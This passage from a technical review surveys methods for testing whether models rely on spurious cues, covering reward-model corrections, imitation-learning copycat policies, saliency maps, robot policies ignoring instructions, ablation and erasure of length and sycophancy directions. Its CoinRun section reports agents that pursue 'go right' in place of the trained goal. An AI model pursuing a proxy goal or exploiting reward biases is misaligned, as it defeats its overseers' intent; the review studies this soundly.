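Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot always show whether the correction will work in training. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. The cases differ only in the language model that training starts from. Depending on that model, the correction works, works but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another, or makes the answers worse.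 The test set cannot distinguish these outcomes because training moves the language model towards answers that the set doesn't represent.

The result of a counterfactual test is likewise limited to the range of answers the auditor edited. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction on the answers a language model produces when it optimises the corrected reward. They advise starting from at least two different models and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. When they re-examined a published correction for length, they found that the average size of the correlation between reward and length had fallen from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four leading reward models now favoured the shorter ones, and in three of the four the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

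## Changing the environment to test a policy

A judge reads two answers and returns a verdict, so an auditor can change one cue and compare the verdicts. Policies are harder to test because each action affects what the policy observes next. Suppose the auditor paints a lit brake light onto one frame of a drive and the policy brakes. The car slows down, so later frames differ from those in the original drive, and after a few seconds the two drives have little in common. Only the first action after the change can be compared with everything else held fixed.

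A cue that rarely changes a policy's action can still determine how a run ends. If the cue has an independent 1% chance of changing each action, the chance that it changes at least one in a run of 200 actions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Whether a changed action affects the outcome depends on where it happens, since the policy can correct a mistake on an empty road but not next to a cliff.

Researchers can test reliance directly by replaying a recorded run, changing the cue in the recorded frames, and comparing the actions the policy would take with and without the change. They can also change the environment itself, let the policy act, and see how the run ends. This shows how much the cue matters in practice, but the result also includes the effects of everything that follows the first changed action. *EgoOddball* (2026), which concerns systems that monitor robots for signs of failure,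 recommends running these as separate tests. For the second, it proposes disturbing some runs at random and giving others a sham disturbance.

The auditor also has to choose what to change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish three kinds of intervention on a game:

- A distortion changes pixels but leaves the state of the game alone. The blurring behind many saliency maps is an example.
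- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the meaning that the test is about, such as mirroring a wall of bricks.
- A "fat-hand" intervention changes more than the tester intended. Teleporting the player to a new position also changes its distance from every enemy.

Distortions are the easiest to make, but they produce pictures that the game could never show, and the policy's response to them may not reflect how it behaves in the normal game.

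### Why more information made policies worse

de Haan and colleagues point out that the dashboard brake light is one case of a general problem. An expert's past actions leave traces in later observations, and since experts often continue what they were doing, the traces predict the next action. When the policy takes over, its own actions leave the traces.

They tested this on two simple control tasks and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which was printed on the screen in the Atari games, as in the later gaze studies. In the control tasks, the comparison policies received random noise instead, so both sets of policies had the same number of inputs. All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action predicted slightly better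 but scored lower when they played. Across the tasks, policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely.

The same pattern had already appeared in a driving experiment without a planted cue. de Haan and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA-V, which compared a policy that saw the car's recent path with one that did not. The policy that saw the path predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it averaged more collisions when driving (6.49 against 3.38), though both collision counts varied a lot.

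More information can hurt a policy by letting it learn the easy rule of repeating the last action. Held-out recordings cannot expose this, because the expert produced them too. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for cases where the policy infers the last action from earlier observations.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work rejected this diagnosis and blamed covariate shift, in which the policy's own errors take it into situations the recordings don't cover. But de Haan and colleagues' comparison policies also had to cope with their own errors and did well, so the previous action must explain at least the difference between the two groups. The two accounts are compatible, because a cue that works only while the expert is driving will stop working when the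 policy takes over.

de Haan and colleagues' remedy supports their account. They trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and used the rewards to find the best one. On both control tasks, the search settled on a subset without the previous action, and after tens of runs the policy did about as well as one that had never seen it. In Pong, they redrew the picture with the rejected inputs replaced by random values. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, and only the printed digit changed.

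### Moving the coin

Policies that learn by trial and error can pick up spurious cues too. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. Going for the coin and going right earn the same reward on these levels, so training cannot distinguish between them.

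When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, whereas an agent confused by the coin's new position would have died or got stuck. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

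The share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a small effect. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava.

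Moving the coin showed that the agent was not heading for it, but the agent could still have learned either to go right or to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to go right. The agent's critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned something else. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. A gradient map of the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but the map alone would not have shown what the critic valued, let alone what the agent would do.

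Agents went for the coin much more often when only 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. These agents had not seen coins further left during training, so an unfamiliar position alone does not explain why the original agents ignored the coin.

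It is not always clear which feature is spurious. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, so only the designer can say which one the agent should have followed.

### Testing what saliency maps suggest about game players

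Before 2019, researchers mostly explained game-playing agents by looking at saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used such maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims, and changed what the agent saw for only two of those. The further evidence for the third was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

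They then tested three of their own explanations in a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. When they mirrored the bricks, the bright patch did not reappear at the new tunnel, even if they mirrored the ball and paddle too. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right.

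The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was not good evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. But the test measured the map, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels on the side where its own play usually opens them.

The second test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, mostly because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the tests, the correlation between the change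 in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

This is good evidence that the displayed score affects how the agent plays, but weaker evidence that the agent uses it as a guide. The score never counts down in the real game, so the agent might have played badly because the digits were unfamiliar.

The third explanation was that the agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them. It was proposed because enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were only weakly related for most of the five enemies. The clearest relation was for one enemy that tended to be brighter when closer (a correlation of −0.275). But when the researchers moved the enemies, that enemy's correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the others was larger than 0.07 in either direction.

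Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. Each hypothesis should state what concept is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results, so that an experiment can prove it wrong.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Much recent work tests vision-language-action models, policies that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A common benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, complain that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. A policy that has memorised the movements can therefore score over 90%.

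*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates for two of the policies.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Rewritten instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
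| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

A robot needs to take its camera position and starting pose into account, so a policy that fails when they change may lack a skill rather than rely on a shortcut. These figures therefore can't be used to rank the spurious cues that the policies rely on.

A small drop in success can also be a sign that a policy ignores the input that was changed. OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with rewritten instructions, but Fei and colleagues found that on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and policies tended to fetch the original object. In one of several similar examples from Zhou and colleagues, the salad dressing was removed from the scene, and a policy still reached for where it had been and closed its gripper.

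Whether a policy follows instructions depends on whether it needed them in training. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. In one group of LIBERO tasks, ten goals share a single scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. The policy carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in this group. In another group, where each task has its own arrangement of objects, it carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time and did the scene's usual task in at least 97% of runs.

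π0.5, a successor to π0, behaved differently on the second group. It completed the instructed task in 28% of runs, the usual one in 30% and neither in 42%. A study that reported only success would have missed this difference between the two policies, because both mostly failed.

Some newer policies are much less sensitive to appearance. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports one that lost only 1.6 points when the lighting changed and 1.1 points when the background changed. It still had trouble with objects in places that were not in its training data.

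### Telling reliance from unfamiliarity

A policy may fail after a change because it followed a cue to the wrong action, or because it never learned to handle the new situation. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, but this would happen to any policy that needs camera images. To show that a policy relies on a spurious cue, testers have to predict which wrong action it will take.

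One way to test whether a policy relies on a spurious cue is to train it on two tasks, each paired with its own cue, and then swap the cues. The policy has seen each task and each cue before, but not in the new combination. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained policies to fetch a bowl from one of two places, with a different camera angle for each. They then gave each instruction with the other task's camera angle and recorded whether the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed.

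| Policy | Success, usual pairs | Success, exchanged pairs | Went for the wrong bowl, exchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

All four policies failed nearly every exchanged task, but for different reasons. π0 and π0.5 used the camera angle to choose which bowl to fetch. SmolVLA never did this. It relied on the angle in the broad sense that the angle affected its success, but it had been trained on each movement from only one angle and probably couldn't perform it from the other.

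Gerigk and colleagues also penalised attention to the images during training. π0 still went for the wrong bowl in 68% of exchanged runs, which is further evidence that a policy can still use a cue when its attention to that cue is low.

Removing the suspected cue is another useful control. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked three policies to handle objects that had appeared only in the background during training. The policies succeeded in 20% of runs on average. With the usual target removed from the scene, they succeeded in 40% of runs on the same instructions. The instructed objects were just as unfamiliar as before, so the usual target accounts for many of the failures. The remaining failures, in 60% of runs, could be due to unfamiliarity or to other habits that the scene still triggered. Removing an object also simplifies the scene, so a stricter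 test would compare this result with the effect of removing a different object.

An auditor could use a similar placebo for the brake light by painting a lamp of the same size and brightness elsewhere on the dashboard. If the policy brakes for the real lamp but not for the placebo, it is not braking because the image contains unusual pixels.

Researchers can also weaken the link between cue and task in the training data, retrain the policy, and test it on combinations it still hasn't seen. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They trained π0 on two objects, each seen from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles for the test. Its success rate was 0.2, and its shortcut score, a human rating of how far it did the task paired with that angle in training, was 0.6. They then added demonstrations of a third object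 from both angles. Success rose to 0.75 and the shortcut score fell to zero, even though the training data still lacked the swapped pairs. Unfamiliarity with those pairs therefore can't have been the main problem.

Comparing a policy with one trained without the cue can show that the policy doesn't rely on the cue, even if the cue predicts the task. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with one colour for each of ten tasks. Because the square identified the task, a policy trained on these images could have ignored the instructions. Yet when the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Removing or switching the square changed its results by at most five points. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the model they started from, which could already use instructions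 and so had little need to learn the square.

It also helps to pair each change that should alter the action with one that shouldn't. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) includes both a paraphrased instruction, which shouldn't alter the action, and an instruction from another task, which should. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared two tests that both reword instructions and found that they gave conflicting results about the policies, so a single score for robustness to language depends on how the testers wrote the new instructions.

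Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine the two kinds of change in one score. Let R be how much the action changes when it shouldn't, as a fraction of the size of the correct action, and let S be the share of the required change that the policy makes when it should. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

> 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores 0. A policy that reacts strongly to any change also scores 0, because it has R = 1. The test compares single predictions from the same starting point, so runs drifting apart can't affect the result.

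An ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 scored 0.28 for changes to the image, 0.24 for changes to the instruction and 0.19 for changes to the movement so far. In separate trials on a real robot, it failed 68% of the time when a distracting object was near its wrist camera. It also failed 82% of trials that tested whether it would lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. Calculating S requires knowing the correct action after each change, so Liu and colleagues had to record an expert from the same starting point under both conditions.

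## Whether deleting a cue measures use or damage

Fei and colleagues blacked out a robot's cameras, which is a crude form of ablation. Auditors usually delete something much smaller, such as the hospital token on an X-ray or one attention head inside a model. People disagree about what a resulting change in the output means.

Defenders of ablation say that if removing one part of a model changes its output, the output depended on that part. Researchers also don't need to know what the part does before removing it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that the method resembles standard practice in neuroscience and that some researchers have proposed it as the gold standard of evidence about how networks work.

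Critics reply that when a grey rectangle covers the corner of an X-ray, a classifier trained on complete X-rays may change its output because evidence is missing or because the image is unlike its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for about 13 of the 76 points that the first classifier lost, and the rest is probably due to the altered photographs being unlike any it had trained on.

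### What to put in the gap

A researcher who deletes something has to leave something else in its place, and each choice involves an assumption.

| What the researcher does | What the test assumes |
|---|---|
| Deletes words | The remaining text is still normal and means the same apart from the cue |
| Blanks pixels | The model treats the replacement colour as no evidence |
| Sets an internal value to zero | Later layers treat zero as "absent" |
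| Sets an internal value to its average | The average is neutral and occurs in ordinary use |
| Copies in the value from another input | The other input lacks the cue, and its value fits the rest of the run |
| Erases a direction from the internal vectors | The cue lies along that direction, and nothing else the model needs does |

Deleting a cue often changes the input in other ways. Deleting "not" from "not dreadful" reverses the meaning of a review. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black square over a lung can look like air rather than missing information.

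The choice of replacement matters just as much inside a model. Suppose one internal value in a pneumonia classifier is 6 when the scan has the token and 4 when it doesn't, and half of all scans have the token. Later layers add 3 × (value − 4) to the score for pneumonia, so the token raises the score by 6. On a scan with the token, the four replacements give these results:

- Zero lowers the score by 18, three times the token's real effect, because the value is never near zero in ordinary use.
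- The average, 5, lowers the score by 3.
- The value from a scan without the token lowers it by 6, which is correct.
- The value from a random scan lowers it by 6 half the time and by 0 otherwise, or 3 on average.

Zero is a better replacement value than the average for an internal feature that is inactive on most inputs, because zero is its usual value. The average is better for an attention head that adds the same vector to every input. Setting that head to zero might break the model, even though its constant output can't carry information about whether a cue is present.

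Replacement values taken from other inputs are ones the model really produces, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation because the effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt. If the other input differs only in the cue, this method becomes activation patching. For attention heads, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead spreads a head's attention evenly over all the positions it can attend to, so the head still collects information but no longer selects it.

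### Training again without the cue

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to remove and retrain, or ROAR. They designed it to test saliency maps:

1. Use the map to rank the pixels in every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy on altered test pictures.

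If the map finds informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all failed this test, although they had seemed effective without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better than random. These rankings need some caution because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the benchmark has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is.

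An auditor could test a suspected cue with the same procedure, blanking the hospital token in every scan and training a new classifier. This measures how useful the token is to a learner that has the rest of the scan. If accuracy stays at 90%, the new classifier may have learned to recognise the hospital from the border of the scan, while the original classifier might still change half its diagnoses when the token is blanked. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model that produced the map, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed.

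A drop in accuracy after retraining without a cue can show that the original model used it. If the original scores 90% and no classifier can exceed 80% without the cue, the original must be using it. By the same reasoning, Pruthi and colleagues' networks still used gender words. But if the original scores only 80%, it may never have learned the cue, even if the cue would have improved its accuracy.

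Retraining can also hide what a model uses. Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were related to the label, though all 16 shared a common source of noise. They trained a linear model, then removed inputs, starting with the 12 unrelated ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it held until they began removing the other four. They take this as evidence that a test without retraining can make useless inputs look important.

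For an auditor, however, the test without retraining was arguably more accurate. Replacing an input with a constant can harm a linear model's predictions only if the model gives that input some weight. The original model therefore relied on the 12 inputs, even though a retrained model could manage without them. It probably used them to subtract the shared noise from the other four.

### Information that a model encodes but does not use

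Ravichander and colleagues' probes recovered the tense of sentences from a model that did not need it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing such information to test whether a model uses it. They train a linear probe to predict a property from the model's internal vectors, remove the directions the probe relies on, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and check whether its predictions get worse.

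They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicts words. In their first setting, BERT could see the word it had to predict in the input, so it was right 94.0% of the time. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet after they erased this information, BERT's accuracy was 94.2%. The result for the ends of phrases was similar. Across six grammatical and semantic properties, how accurately a probe could detect a property had almost no relation to how much erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy (a rank correlation of about 0.09).

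These results concern only the final step of predicting a word. When the word was hidden from BERT, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point or less more than erasing random directions did. Erasing the information from middle layers caused the largest losses. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them at the end.

Erasing information from a model can give a misleading result even when the model doesn't use that information. Information can also be easy to read but unused. For example, suppose a reward model's last vector has two entries, quality and length, and the reward equals the first entry. A probe can read length perfectly from the second entry, but erasing that entry changes no rewards.

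Now suppose a researcher looks for the "length direction" by comparing long answers with short ones, in data where the long answers are also better. The direction might come out as p = (0.6, 0.8), which is partly quality. Erasing it from a vector h means computing

> h − (p·h) p

For an answer with h = (1, 0), deleting the cue gives (0.64, −0.48), so the reward falls from 1 to 0.64. In this test, the model appears to rely on length even though it ignores it.

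Elazar and colleagues use two controls to help distinguish use of a property from damage caused by erasing it. In the first, they erase the same number of random directions, which should do less harm if the property matters. In the second, they give the true labels of the property back to the model and retrain the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something else as well.

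*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original procedure with gentler ones, including mean projection, which removes only one direction for each value of the property. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before erasure, and the table shows its accuracy after each kind of erasure.

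| Property | Original procedure | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the original procedure removed more than 760 directions from vectors with 768 entries, and removing random directions instead lowered accuracy even more. The collapse in accuracy was therefore no evidence that BERT uses grammar. Mean projection removed 41 and 45 directions for the same properties. Removing these directions still lowered accuracy by 15 and 29 points, while removing random ones had almost no effect, which is good evidence that BERT uses both properties.

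The finding about phrase boundaries survives this criticism. Erasing too much would normally exaggerate a loss, and in that case there was none.

### When either cause is enough

Suppose a judge gives a positive verdict if either a spurious cue or the answer's content is positive, like the policy that braked for either a pedestrian or a lit lamp. Suppose also that the cue and the content are both positive in the answer being judged.

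| Cue | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Positive |
| Deleted | Present | Positive |
| Present | Deleted | Positive |
| Deleted | Deleted | Negative |

Suppose a judge model reaches a certain verdict if its input contains either the cue or a second feature, and the input contains both. Deleting one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately might conclude that the judge uses neither. If the judge required both, deleting either one would flip the verdict, and each would seem wholly responsible. Single deletions therefore can't show how much of the verdict is due to each feature. One way to divide the responsibility is to average each feature's effect over both orders of deletion. When either feature is enough, deleting the cue has no effect if it is deleted first and the whole effect if it is deleted second, so the cue gets half the responsibility.

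Testing the judge on answers with poor content is a simpler way to find out whether it relies on the cue, just as testing the policy on frames of empty road showed that it relied on the lamp. Recording the score as well as the verdict also helps if the judge adds up evidence. For example, if the cue and the content each add 3 to the score and a positive verdict needs only 1, deleting the cue lowers the score from 6 to 3 without changing the verdict. If the judge followed a strict "either" rule, deleting the cue would not change the score.

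Both causes in that example were at work from the start, but a network can also change how its later layers behave after a researcher removes an earlier part. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named person plays. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and how far that logit fell when they removed the layer's output. The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer might also disrupt later ones.

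Removing one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly added 2.0 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

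Some of this compensation arises because transformers rescale their final vector to a standard size before producing an answer. Suppose that vector is (3, 4) and only the first entry raises the answer's score. The vector's length is 5, so rescaling turns the 3 into 0.6. If a researcher removes a head that supplied (2, 2), the vector becomes (1, 2), and rescaling turns the 1 into about 0.45. Dividing by the original length would have given 0.2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this effect in a small model, in a head so late that only the rescaling could compensate for its removal. The paper also found that compensation is noisy and hard to summarise in one number.

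Removing part of a model leaves the cue in the input, so the rest of the network may recover it. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time, and probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A small effect from an internal ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a cue. Deleting the cue from the input avoids this problem. If later layers compensate using other evidence, that compensation is part of how the output depends on the cue.

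### Interpreting a drop, or no drop

A drop in performance after a cue is deleted is good evidence that the model used the cue if damage to the image would have produced a different result. For example, if a classifier uses the token on an X-ray, blanking the token should have more effect than blanking an equal patch elsewhere. If the classifier uses the token to guess the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia, blanking it should lower the scores of scans from hospitals with high rates and raise the scores of the others. It should also improve the diagnosis of scans on which the token was misleading, and damage rarely makes a model more accurate.

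Unchanged performance after deleting a cue is evidence that the model doesn't rely on it only if the test could have detected a drop. The input must contain the cue, the other evidence must not be enough to determine the answer, and the deletion must remove every copy of the cue. After erasing a cue from a model's internal representations, a researcher can train a new probe to check whether later layers have recovered it. As with saliency maps, it also helps to try the procedure first on a model that relies on a planted cue.

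### Deleting shortcuts from classifiers and reward models

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, deleted a shortcut from a classifier built on a small language model. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. Before the deletion, they tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

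To find out what the classifier was using, the researchers split the model's internal vectors into features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set. People can often recognise what each of these features responds to. The researchers identified 67 features that affected the classifier's output and inspected the text that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

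| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the same biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on the worst group, such as male nurses, more than tripled. Damage can't plausibly explain this gain, so the original classifier must have relied on at least some of the deleted features. Retraining raised accuracy further, which suggests that the deletion also somewhat damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions.

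The method didn't require anyone to suspect gender in advance, or to collect labelled biographies that broke the correlation between gender and profession. But it can only delete what the autoencoders capture. They failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's vectors, so the method would have missed a cue there.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, erased directions from five reward models. To find the direction for length, they wrote longer versions of correct answers to school mathematics questions, then took the difference between the average vectors of the long and short versions. Because both versions were correct, this direction was less likely to include quality than the one in the two-entry example above. They erased it just before the step that produces the reward, so no later layers could compensate.

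The table shows how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, before and after the erasure. The incorrect answers were about as long as the short correct ones.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
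| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, picked out long correct answers only because it rewarded length. The four newer models penalised long answers. Erasing the direction made these four more accurate on long answers, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B, and hardly affected their accuracy on short ones. This is much better evidence that a model uses the cue than DeBERTa's drop in accuracy. DeBERTa's accuracy on short answers was already near chance, so its results there could not show whether the erasure had done damage.

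Erasing a direction for hedging also worked well. Before erasure, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made the models 9 to 31 points less likely to prefer it to an incorrect one. Afterwards, the penalty was at most 2 points, and in two models it became a small bonus. Average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models stayed at 70.1%.

On multiple-choice mathematics questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied much less with the position of the correct answer after the erasure, with the standard deviation across positions falling from 27.7 to 4.3 points. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. That model's accuracy still depended on position, so the erasure had little effect because the researchers had erased the wrong directions, or too few, and not because the model ignored position.

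Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Erasing a direction for agreement reduced this rate in Skywork-Qwen-8B from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of reasoning tasks. But on questions that the model had got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, erasing such a direction raised agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics questions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered acceptance of correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%. The drop in both rates in Skywork-Qwen-8B is what we would expect if the direction represents agreement in general, whereas the AllenAI-Llama-8B result looks more like damage.

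Fein and colleagues also report that rewards correlate with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models, with correlations of up to 0.37. They consider this another bias that simple erasure would not fix. But their evidence is only correlational, so it doesn't show that the reward models rely on style.

#### Where image networks encode a shortcut

In both of these studies, the researchers could delete a shortcut because they could find the directions it lay along. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares how easily a shortcut can be deleted this way in two kinds of image network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The task was to recognise malignant skin lesions. Nearly half the benign training pictures contained a coloured patch, but none of the malignant ones did. The convolutional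 network recognised 57% of the malignant test pictures without patches, but only 37% when the researchers added patches to them.

They scored each unit in the last layer by how much of its Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the patch. In the convolutional network the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8, so some units seemed to specialise in the patch. The transformer's scores were lower on average (0.23 against 0.40) and showed no clear group of patch units. But a heatmap's location doesn't establish what a unit contributes. Deleting the convolutional network's highest-scoring units only raised its accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to 40%, so most of the shortcut's effect must have come through other units.

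Retraining only the final classification step on balanced data worked far better. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 71% in the convolutional network and from 16% to 76% in the transformer. The average patch scores hardly changed, which suggests that the networks still encoded the patch but used it differently.

Le and colleagues also found what may be a real case of the "either" rule. They kept the convolutional network's weights fixed and searched for a set of connections to delete, each time using training data that left out one group of pictures. When they left out benign lesions with patches, the resulting network was almost equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch. When they left out benign lesions without patches, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%. Both networks still classified more than 90% of benign lesions with patches correctly. The researchers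 conclude that the original network could recognise these pictures from either the patch or the lesion itself.

This conclusion is less certain because the search for connections to delete was itself a kind of training. In the second search, every training picture without a patch was malignant, so the search may have favoured connections that link a missing patch to cancer. The fall to 18% does not necessarily mean that the search deleted a part of the model that recognises benign lesions.

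## Whether tracing the cue inside the model adds evidence

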